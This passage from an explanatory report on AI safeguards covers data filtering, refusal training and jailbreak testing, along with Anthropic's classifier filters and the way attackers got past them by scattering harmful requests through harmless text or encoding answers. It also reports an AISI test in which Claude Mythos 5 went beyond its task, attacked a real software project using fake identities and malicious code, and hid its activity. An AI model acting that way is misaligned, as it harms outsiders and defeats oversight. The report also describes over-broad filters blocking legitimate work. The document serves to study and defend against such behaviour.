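| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million tokens |

Masking was as durable as the broadest filter and left the model with more knowledge of medicine and chemistry, but training needed about 5% more computing power to reach the same general ability.

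The method's main attraction is that it tolerates labelling errors. Once the reserved weights begin to specialise, unlabelled text on the subject tends to change them too. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the subject to remove. When they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, the finished model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. A filter that missed the same text would have left all of it in the training data. The leakage shrank as the models grew, although the largest in this comparison had only 64 million parameters.

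One training run produces two models, one with the reserved weights and one without, so a developer could keep the complete version for vetted biologists. Nobody yet knows whether the method works at the scale of leading models. Shilov and colleagues call their results a proof of concept. Their models were too small for tests of dangerous ability, so they measured how well the models predicted text instead.

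### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI has published a rare comparison on a model near the frontier, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026 and whose weights it released in November. During development, the company noticed that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the improvement to security content in the data for a middle stage of training and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

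Moonshot tested Kimi K3.1 Pro against a version trained without the cuts. Each model had three attempts to build a working exploit for a recently disclosed flaw, given the source code and a short hint. The version without the cuts succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, the released model on 81%, and the earlier Kimi K3 on 33.3%, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

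The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the roughly 57 points that the new training would otherwise have added to the score. One reason may be that the cuts came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about security in pre-training. Another reason may be that finding and exploiting a flaw relies heavily on reading code, guessing what is wrong and testing the guess, all of which the general coding tasks teach. The published figures don't show how much each reason contributed.

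Moonshot aimed only to avoid advancing what freely available models can do in cyberattacks. Tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that even this was difficult. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's leading model of June 2026 on three new simulated networks and was the first open-weight model to reach that level. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

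### Why planning skill is harder to remove

The successful experiments removed subjects such as virology, medicine or Spanish, which have their own vocabulary and documents. Planning has no distinct vocabulary or set of documents. A model could learn to order the steps of the pension theft from project schedules and accounting manuals. It could learn to anticipate a suspicious bank clerk from chess commentary, novels or histories of negotiation, and to recover from a setback by reading how engineers repaired a failed system. A filter that deleted all this text would also leave the model unable to plan useful work such as a clinical trial.

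Unlearning has the same difficulty in its objective. If the criminal plans in the forget set and the useful plans in the retain set both depend on predicting how people will respond, damaging that skill makes the model worse at both. The model could instead learn to perform badly only when a plan looks criminal, but it would keep the skill, and a user who disguised the purpose could still get the plan. Confining the skill to removable weights would fail for a similar reason. The training process has to separate the unwanted material from the rest, and training on useful plans would build the same skill into the weights the developer means to keep.

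This argument rests more on reasoning than on direct tests, since none of these experiments tried to remove planning skill. It may be too strong for some components of planning. Concealment, for example, matters more in fraud than in running a clinical trial, so a developer could leave out exercises that reward a model for avoiding detection. But security testers, fraud investigators and game designers also have to reason about concealment, and a model can partly reconstruct the skill from general knowledge of what people notice. Judging by the Kimi result, such cuts might measurably reduce the skill but leave it strong. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities closely tied to beneficial ones, and give offensive and defensive hacking as the example.

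A model can also get the missing facts from a search tool or from the user's request. In *Deep Ignorance*, adding circuit breaking largely stopped the filtered models from using a passage supplied in the request, but no combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

*Deep Ignorance* observes that if a model can find a fact by searching, a person usually can too, so the model adds little. This holds for a single fact, but a strong planner can add more by working out which facts the plan lacks, recognising them in unfamiliar literature and combining them. A model may also infer a missing fact rather than find it. Casper and colleagues cite research in which models inferred knowledge that was only implicit in their training data, and ask whether dangerous abilities could emerge from filtered text.

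### When a missing step breaks a plan

Removing facts can still be worthwhile, because a plan needs all of its essential steps to work. Suppose a plan has five such steps, each with an 80% chance of success. The whole plan then has a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of success. If losing specialist knowledge cuts one step's chance to 8%, the plan's chance falls to about 3%, even if the other four steps are as likely to succeed as before. But if the user has a 75% chance of finding the missing knowledge elsewhere, that step's chance rises back to 62% and the plan's chance to about 25%. The value of removing the knowledge therefore depends mostly on how hard it is to replace.

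Removal is best suited to biological and chemical weapons, because some of the necessary knowledge is precise, appears in few documents and has no everyday substitute. *Deep Ignorance* proposes that filtering works on such knowledge but not on general tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. Working out a missing laboratory step by trial and error is also slow and expensive, and novices often fail at such steps even with good instructions. Removal protects less against a trained biologist, who may already know the step and want help only with the rest of the plan.

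Cyberattacks are harder to prevent this way because people need much of the same knowledge to write and defend software. An agent can also discover by experiment what its training left out, since a computer shows almost at once whether an attempt has worked. In Moonshot's test, the source code and the hint supplied many of the facts that a model would otherwise have needed from its training. Removal may still leave the model without some specialised techniques, or make an attack slower and more expensive.

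Removing knowledge barely helps against the pension scheme, or against most fraud, blackmail and political intimidation. It doesn't help at all against the fund's own misaligned agent, which needs to know the accounts and the approval procedure to do its job.

Filtering might nevertheless make an agent less likely to form such a plan. Chen and colleagues suggest removing research papers that describe how AI systems could deceive or sabotage their developers, along with documents that encourage such behaviour. They expect this could make models less able and less inclined to misbehave, but they have not tested it. The effect on ability would probably be small in a model that can work out for itself how to mislead a trustee. The effect on inclination is uncertain, because in some toxicity experiments that *Deep Ignorance* reviews, models trained on filtered data were easier to push into bad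 behaviour than models that had seen examples of it.

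## Training models to decline harmful planning

Post-training can teach a model when not to use its planning skill, without removing the skill. Developers want the model to refuse only harmful requests, which is hard because a harmful request and a harmless one can call for almost the same answer. For example, a thief might ask for a plan to steal a pension fund's reserves. Someone else might ask, without giving a reason, how a forged payment approval could get past the fund's trustees. The fund's auditor might ask the same question so that they can fix the weakness.

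### How developers teach refusal

The simplest method is to train the model on example requests paired with good answers, including polite refusals. The thief's request resembles many of the refused ones, so the model declines it. But the auditor also mentions forgery, and a model that has learned to react to such words rather than to the purpose behind them will refuse the auditor too. The model could either answer or refuse the request without a reason, depending on which examples that request resembles.

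Preference ratings allow finer distinctions. People, or another model, compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a preference model, which gives each answer a score, r. The usual formula for the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

so equal scores mean an even chance and a lead of 2 means about 88%. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the main model to write answers that score highly. Raters can mark down a needless refusal to the auditor. When nobody has given a reason, they can favour an explanation of ordinary payment controls over both a flat refusal and a forger's manual. The scores are a poor guide, though, in situations unlike those the raters saw.

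Written principles are meant to cover situations that the training examples don't. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a constitution, a document about how Claude should behave and why. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to use it, in which a model drafts an answer, compares it with the relevant section and rewrites it to fit. The developer then trains the model on the rewritten version. A developer can also train the model on documents that discuss the principles before teaching it how to respond. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models with identical later training could adopt different values if these documents had taught them different principles. A principle about helping people protect their own organisations would favour helping a pension fund's auditor, even if no training example involved a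 pension fund.

Some developers also train the model to reason about a written policy before it answers, a method OpenAI calls deliberative alignment. The model recalls the relevant rules in its chain of thought and works out how they apply. For the request that gives no reason, it could consider both the rule against helping with fraud and the many accountants who might ask the same thing, and then ask what the information is for. This reasoning may also expose a thief who has disguised the request, because the model considers what the steps would accomplish together.

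A model can do all this and still only choose between complying and refusing. "Safe completions", another OpenAI method, instead rewards the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits. Suppose graders score each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, h, and for safety, s, and the reward is h × s. For the request without a reason, a full forgery plan might score 0.9 for helpfulness but 0.05 for safety, for a reward of 0.045. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation of how approval procedures work and why organisations should confirm large payments separately might score 0.6 and 0.95, for a reward of 0.57. The thief would get a refusal, perhaps with an offer of lawful help, and the auditor would get a detailed answer about closing the gap.

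OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra answers unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. But safe completions work better for requests for dangerous facts than for requests for dangerous plans. An answer about a pathogen can leave out the hazardous details and still teach some biology. In the pension theft example, the outline may be the most useful part, since a thief who learns whom to approach first and which approval to leave until last already has much of the plan. Graders therefore have to consider which steps an answer gives and in what order, as well as how much detail it includes.

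No form of refusal training lets a model verify who is asking. A thief can copy an auditor's request word for word, including the claim to be an auditor. OpenAI partly addresses this by training Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts the company has flagged as higher risk, which makes refusal depend on evidence from outside the conversation.

### Refusal under jailbreak testing

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests on the company's own set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training methods and describes it as a gain in the model itself, separate from the classifiers around it. The announcement does not give the number of requests, the types of jailbreak or the number of attempts at each, so outsiders cannot calculate a margin of error or judge how hard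 the tests were. It also does not report how often Astra refused legitimate security requests, although OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants.

The share of prohibited requests that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. At that rate, a persistent attacker would still have about a 51% chance of succeeding within eight attempts if the attempts were independent. In practice they are not, because one disguise may fail every time while another works on request after request. The attacker's chance then depends on whether they find a disguise that works, and a fixed set of tests doesn't measure how likely that is. OpenAI also runs automated attackers that look for new jailbreaks, and it retests the model on jailbreaks found earlier.

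### Teaching cases and teaching reasons

Refusal training can include only a tiny fraction of the situations a model will meet, so its value depends on how well it generalises. Kutasov and colleagues studied this with harmful plans that nobody had requested. In their fictional scenarios, a Claude model worked as an agent with a strong goal and could advance it by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of tests. The researchers then gave it different kinds of extra training.

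| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also gives ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More dilemmas with ethical reasons | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

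Even training on 30 million tokens of good behaviour in nearly identical situations had only a modest effect. Adding the reasons for that behaviour helped much more. The advice data matched the best result with one twenty-eighth as much text, even though it contained only conversations in which a person, not the AI, had to make the difficult choice. The quality of the advice data depended heavily on having a model rewrite each answer to fit the constitution, and without that step the rate of misconduct was 19%.

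Training on cases like the test also made the test less useful, because it reduced misconduct on the test but not on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such cases, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such cases.

Kutasov and colleagues trace the original failures mainly to gaps in the training of the Claude 4 models, which learned to be harmless almost entirely from conversations without software tools. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to these conversations helped, even though the tools were of no use for the requests. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when a scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if its training had tied good conduct to one character. A model that refuses to help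 a thief in a chat may therefore behave differently when it manages a fund's accounts under another name.

These results come from one company's models, mostly smaller and older ones, and from three types of misconduct. A training method can also generalise much better than another without generalising well enough. Anthropic had applied the better methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, presumably including Claude Mythos 5, which was released in June 2026 and attacked strangers the following month.

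### The attack on a real software project

The AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity exercise in which models had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs across seven models. The institute left internet access on so that the models could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability.

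In the worst run, Mythos 5 turned to the public internet and chose a real open-source project, whose maintainer it took to be part of the exercise. It researched the people who ran the project and submitted a change containing malicious code. It then created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also sent messages and files intended to get people, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. On GitHub, which hosted the project, an agent left public offers to collaborate with other agents on the same exercise, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left behind.

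This plan had stages and fallbacks. Like the pension scheme, it began with studying the target, gaining trust and faking authority. It failed because the maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused it. On 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned activity began, the institute's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test system and stopped every run within an hour. The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, and found no evidence that they caused harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs included such actions.

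The institute contributed to this behavior by not telling the models to avoid deceiving people or to use the internet only for tools. It had thought such instructions unnecessary for models with alignment training. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible to solve within its limits. But the model acted this way even in some runs where it had the information it needed to solve the task as intended.

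These conditions make the incident a poor guide to how often a public product would do the same. Anthropic found four incidents at another testing partner, where Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts for other incidents and found none as serious. There has been at least one milder case outside testing, in which, according to Anthropic, an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a volunteer to pressure him into accepting its code after he had rejected it.

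### Replaying the attack

During the attack, Mythos 5 described its targets as "personas", meaning characters in the exercise. If it had simply been mistaken about them, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this for the institute by replaying the incident in a simulation with no internet access (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026).

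When an agent's history grows too long to process, software replaces it with a summary and the agent continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, removed its misleading language, and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real. With each version, they let the model continue the task for up to 50 turns and separately asked it whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the exercise permitted one.

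With about four added statements, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But even with all 16 statements, it continued the attack in all 25 replays, counting both preparation for a harmful action and attempts at one. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 replays. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may generalise less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions about its situation.

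Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked even in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models: Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

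Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. When Mythos 5 argued that its target was simulated, it often argued badly. It treated a file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers use such assistants. It also argued that a responsible exercise would never require an attack on a stranger, so the stranger must be part of the exercise. This assumes that the exercise required the attack. The researchers catalogued 15 types of invalid argument, all for the conclusion that the target was simulated.

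Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model reaches conclusions that would let it finish the task rather than those the evidence supports. They suspect that training rewards this habit when it leads to completed tasks, but their evidence is indirect because they could not examine how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also identifies motivated reasoning as a cause, along with a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Motivated reasoning is a problem for any method that relies on the model to reason about a policy before acting, because the model can use the extra reasoning to justify ignoring a rule as well as to apply it.

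### Why models stopped

To test whether the incident was a one-off, the institute built 100 simulated exercises in which a model had already failed several times and the internet appeared to be available. Järviniemi and colleagues recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
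|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 stopped mostly because it met or expected obstacles, so its score is weak evidence about what a more capable model with the same inclinations would do. Opus 5.5 stopped mostly because the attack was wrong or outside its task, which is what refusal training is meant to produce. But the newer Claude models also suspected they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2%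 of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

OpenAI's own tests ranked its models in the opposite order. In *Path to Astra*, the company reports giving models very difficult hacking tasks along with an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra never did. This may partly be because Astra obeys explicit prohibitions much better than implied ones. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) examined the ten exercises in which Astra had most often attacked outsiders. When they added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, these attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

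Astra also asked for permission in 82% of its runs on those ten exercises. It always received an automated reply telling it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs Astra treated this reply as approval, sometimes after noting that no human had written it. Astra's results are harder to interpret than the others' because in 89% of runs across the full set of exercises it said its tools were returning fabricated results. It may have attacked because it correctly believed that nobody could be hurt. However, in July Mythos 5 said much the same about targets that were real.

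### Where refusal can be relied on

Refusal is most dependable when a person states a harmful aim openly in a conversation like those in training, such as a thief asking for a theft plan. It requires no extra software after training. Against someone skilled at disguising requests, a 91.5% rate is useful as one of several layers of protection but too low to rely on alone. If the model's weights are public, that protection lasts only until someone retrains the model.

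Training a model to decline harmful planning is much less dependable when the model makes the plan itself. Astra refused most jailbroken requests from people, yet in nearly a third of the institute's simulations it tried to carry out an attack that nobody had requested. The tests are too different to compare their rates directly, but a model that refuses harmful requests may still pursue harmful plans of its own. If the pension fund's trustees asked their agent whether it should forge an approval, it would probably say no, but they would learn little about what it would do after many hours of failing to reach its target return.

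The trustees could reduce the risk by stating the agent's limits explicitly, which takes almost no effort and greatly reduced attacks by both Mythos 5 and Astra. But 3 attacks in 25 runs, or 4 in 49, is still far too many for an agent that handles other people's savings. The fund also needs controls that work whatever the agent decides, such as a bank that will not release a payment until a trustee has confirmed it directly.

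The gap between judgement and action suggests a further safeguard, in which a separate copy of the model, with no task to finish, judges each proposed action before it takes effect. Its judgement would depend on the evidence it received. Before the researchers added their clarifications, Mythos 5 usually failed to recognise the attack as harmful even when they asked it directly, so a copy that saw only the agent's account of events might well have approved the attack.

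## Filtering requests and answers as they happen

Filters use a separate judge to check every request and answer. Nearly all conversations are harmless, so a filter must use little compute and rarely make mistakes. The best-documented filters are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which the company introduced in January 2025 and redesigned in January 2026.

### From written rules to a stopped answer

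Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start with a written list of permitted and prohibited content. They call it a constitution, but it is separate from the document that describes how Claude should behave. Their list for chemical weapons prohibits help with purifying restricted chemicals and permits explanations of high-school chemistry. Without the permitted categories, the filter blocks too many harmless questions on the same subject. A list for the pension scheme might prohibit plans to obtain money with forged approvals and permit explanations of how payment controls work.

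A language model without refusal training then writes thousands of requests in each category, with harmful and harmless answers. Software translates and rephrases these examples and combines them with known jailbreaks, so the filter learns to recognise the same content in many forms. Another model generates new attacks. The researchers also add a large pool of ordinary harmless text. Because the examples are synthetic, a developer who learns of a new danger can edit the list and produce new training data without waiting for real cases.

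The researchers use this data to train two classifiers. One scores the request before the main model answers. The other scores the answer after every token, predicting from the part written so far whether the complete answer will be harmful. If z_s is its raw score after token s, the estimated probability of harm by token t is

p_t = the largest value of 1 / (1 + e^(−z_s)) for any s up to t.

This probability can rise but never fall, so a harmless ending can't offset earlier harmful content. Suppose the threshold is 0.8. An answer about defrauding a pension fund might score 0.1 after its introduction, 0.4 after it describes the fund's approval procedure, and 0.85 when it starts explaining how to forge an approval. The system would stop the answer there, but the user would already have read the earlier parts.

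A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false positives. Under one of these limits, the filters could block at most an extra 0.5% of ordinary multi-turn conversations.

The developer also chooses what happens when a score crosses the threshold. The system can block the request, stop the answer midway, or pass the request to a weaker model. Using a weaker model reduces the harm of false positives because honest users still get some help, but malicious users get some help too.

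### The first version

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version, and about 183 actively took part. The researchers offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten of their questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They focused on universal jailbreaks because a novice attempting a complex scientific process needs reliable answers at many steps. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attacks, nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

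However, that early version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it unusable as a product. The researchers then built a more practical version for chemical weapons. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in their sample of 5,000, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests with unfamiliar jailbreaks, the protected model blocked about 95% of attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without filters.

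The 3,000 hours of human testing and the 0.38-point increase therefore apply to different systems, and the 95% figure comes from a fixed set of automated attacks. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also reports that a bug bounty on the first generation found one universal jailbreak.

The human testers also found a problem outside the classifiers. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the result came from a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. Even a perfectly accurate filter gives little protection if the surrounding software is slow to stop a flagged answer.

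### Judging answers in context

In the first version, one classifier saw only the request and the other saw only the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that exploited this structural weakness. In one, the attacker scattered a harmful request through harmless-looking material. In the other, the attacker got the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only to someone who had seen the question.

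These disguises also made the model less capable, so an attacker who got past the filter might receive a worse answer. On a test of graduate-level science, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally but 49% and 32.3% under two such attacks. The large difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that barely reduces the model's capability.

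Their solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It scores the request first and then keeps scoring as the answer appears. A strange answer about food flavourings may look harmless alone but suspicious next to a request that set up a code. The existing request classifier also worked well on whole exchanges, so the researchers did not need a new training method. But this classifier was larger than the old answer classifier, so using it on every answer made the filters need 50% more computing power.

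### Two stages and internal probes

A developer can reduce the cost by screening all traffic with a cheap classifier and sending only suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a fraction p of exchanges, the average cost is

C = c₁ + p·c₂.

In Cunningham and colleagues' first two-stage system, the first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as the second-stage classifier and passed about 10% of traffic to it. With c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 3, the average compute is 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3, less than half of what running the second-stage classifier on everything would use. The first stage accounts for 1 of those 1.3 units, or 77%, so the best way to save more is to reduce the compute it uses.

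The first stage can be much less accurate than a filter that blocks requests on its own, because the second stage can clear a harmless exchange before the user notices anything. But an attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second. If the first stage sends on 99% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches 94% overall. If the first stage sends on only 80%, the system can't catch more than 80%. The researchers therefore set the first threshold low enough to send on the vast majority of their known attacks.

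The final system replaces the cheap classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula that reads the main model's internal activity. As a language model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a weight learned in training and adds up the results:

z_t = w·a_t + b,

where a_t is the list of activations at token t, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. During training, the researchers averaged this score over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd word would not set off the probe. They also penalised confident false alarms heavily, because in use a single false alarm would cut off the rest of the answer.

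The main model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

The probe forwards about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. In the same units as before, this takes about 0 + 0.055 × 3 = 0.165 units of compute, roughly an eighth of the 1.3 units for the earlier two-stage system. That system already used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, partly because it ran newer models and more efficient software. Together, the two reductions give the reported 40-fold reduction.

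The combination was also more accurate than either part alone. On attacks written by human testers, the probe's scores correlated less with the separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. This agrees with Yang's finding that safeguards of different types add more protection than several of the same type. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

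| System | Computing cost, first version = 100 | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, as rebuilt for comparison | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both separate classifiers | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system uses 40 times less computing power than the exchange classifier and about 29 times less than the first version. Anthropic estimates that it uses roughly 1% of the computing power needed to run Claude Opus 4.

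Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Most of that drop did not come from the new design, since the researchers' rebuilt copy of the first version refused only 0.073% of traffic. The final system refused slightly more traffic than the two before it. The 0.05% comes from a month in which the filter scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking anything.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, in about 198,000 attempts, and found no universal jailbreak. They found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. Testers of the rebuilt first version had found 13 in 695,000 attempts. If the two systems were equally robust, the final one would do at least this well by chance about 15% of the time. The evidence is stronger when the results for all three systems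 that judge answers in context are combined. Testers found eight serious vulnerabilities in those systems in 993,000 attempts, a result that would occur by chance less than 5% of the time if they were only as robust as the rebuilt first version. However, the researchers changed some of the questions and rewards between rounds.

Paid volunteers may also miss flaws that specialists can find. No volunteer found a universal jailbreak for the earlier two-stage system, but experts outside the bounty programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

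### Few harmful conversations among millions

Even a very low false-positive rate produces many false alarms when harmful conversations are rare. Suppose users have 10 million conversations with a model and seek help with serious harm in 10 of them. A filter that detects 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless ones would flag 9 harmful conversations and about 5,000 harmless ones, so only about 1 flag in 557 would be correct.

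In general, if h is the share of conversations that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

dh / (dh + f(1 − h)).

Better detection hardly helps, because even if the filter caught all 10 harmful conversations, only 1 flag in 501 would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall by a factor of more than 500, to about 0.00009%. The result depends heavily on h, which nobody knows precisely. With 1,000 harmful conversations instead of 10, about 15% of flags would be correct.

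The harm from these errors depends on what the developer does with flagged conversations. Blocking 5,000 harmless conversations out of 10 million is a minor nuisance, but banning or reporting 5,000 innocent people would be indefensible. Staff could review the flagged conversations first. At five minutes each, that would take about 420 hours, which a large company could afford. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the review would take more than 40,000 hours.

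The rate of false flags can also be much higher for some groups than the average. If biologists had 0.1% of the 10 million conversations but received half of the 5,000 false flags, the filter would interrupt a quarter of their conversations. Sharma and colleagues similarly found that their filters increased refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic.

### Claude Fable 5

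Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with much broader filters that covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a filter flags a request in Claude's apps, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Developers who connect directly to Fable 5 receive a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up their own fallback.

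Anthropic reported that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier 0.05%, because a session can contain many requests and the new filters covered more subjects. At that rate, up to 500,000 of every 10 million sessions could be interrupted. Anthropic accepted this to release the model sooner. It set the filters with a large "safety margin", a band of requests that are probably harmless but close enough to dangerous ones that the filters block them too.

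The filters worked well when nobody tried to evade them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that the cybersecurity filter flagged 407 of 410 attempts to exploit software flaws in a test, after an average of 27 turns. In another test, an automated attacker sought help with short hacking tasks by splitting them into parts and restarting each time it was blocked. It completed 5% of the tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8, which had weaker filters.

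Skilled testers at the AI Security Institute made more progress, finding a jailbreak within hours that worked on single questions about attacking computers. About two days later, they had extended it to some tasks with several steps, though they could not yet complete long tasks reliably. Anthropic said it expected the filters only to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, not to be perfect.

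Legitimate users soon complained. The Context (2026) reports that, according to the security specialist Matt Suiche, asking Fable 5 to write secure code was enough to trigger a downgrade. Suiche thought the filter was reacting to keywords. It actually used a probe followed by a language-model classifier, but such a filter can still learn to associate security vocabulary with danger. Constantin (2026), in *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, reports that other users' sessions stopped in the middle of harmless tasks.

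A fourth safeguard, covering work on building advanced AI models, caused a different dispute. Anthropic at first hid the safeguard's effects, writing in the original system card that it would "not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The safeguard would make Fable 5 less effective, for example by altering the user's instructions or the model's internal activity, rather than switch to another model. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

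Hiding a safeguard makes it harder for attackers to learn what triggers it. But it also prevents honest users from noticing and reporting mistakes, and a researcher could publish misleading results without knowing that the safeguard had limited the model's answers. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" after AI researchers protested, and made the safeguard visible within days of the launch. The requests it flagged then went to Opus 4.8 with a notice, like other flagged requests.

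In August Anthropic narrowed the biology filter, which at launch had blocked almost every biology question. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company listed permitted and prohibited content in more detail, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork now reached Fable 5. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, by then to the newer Claude Opus 5, so professional biologists gained much less.

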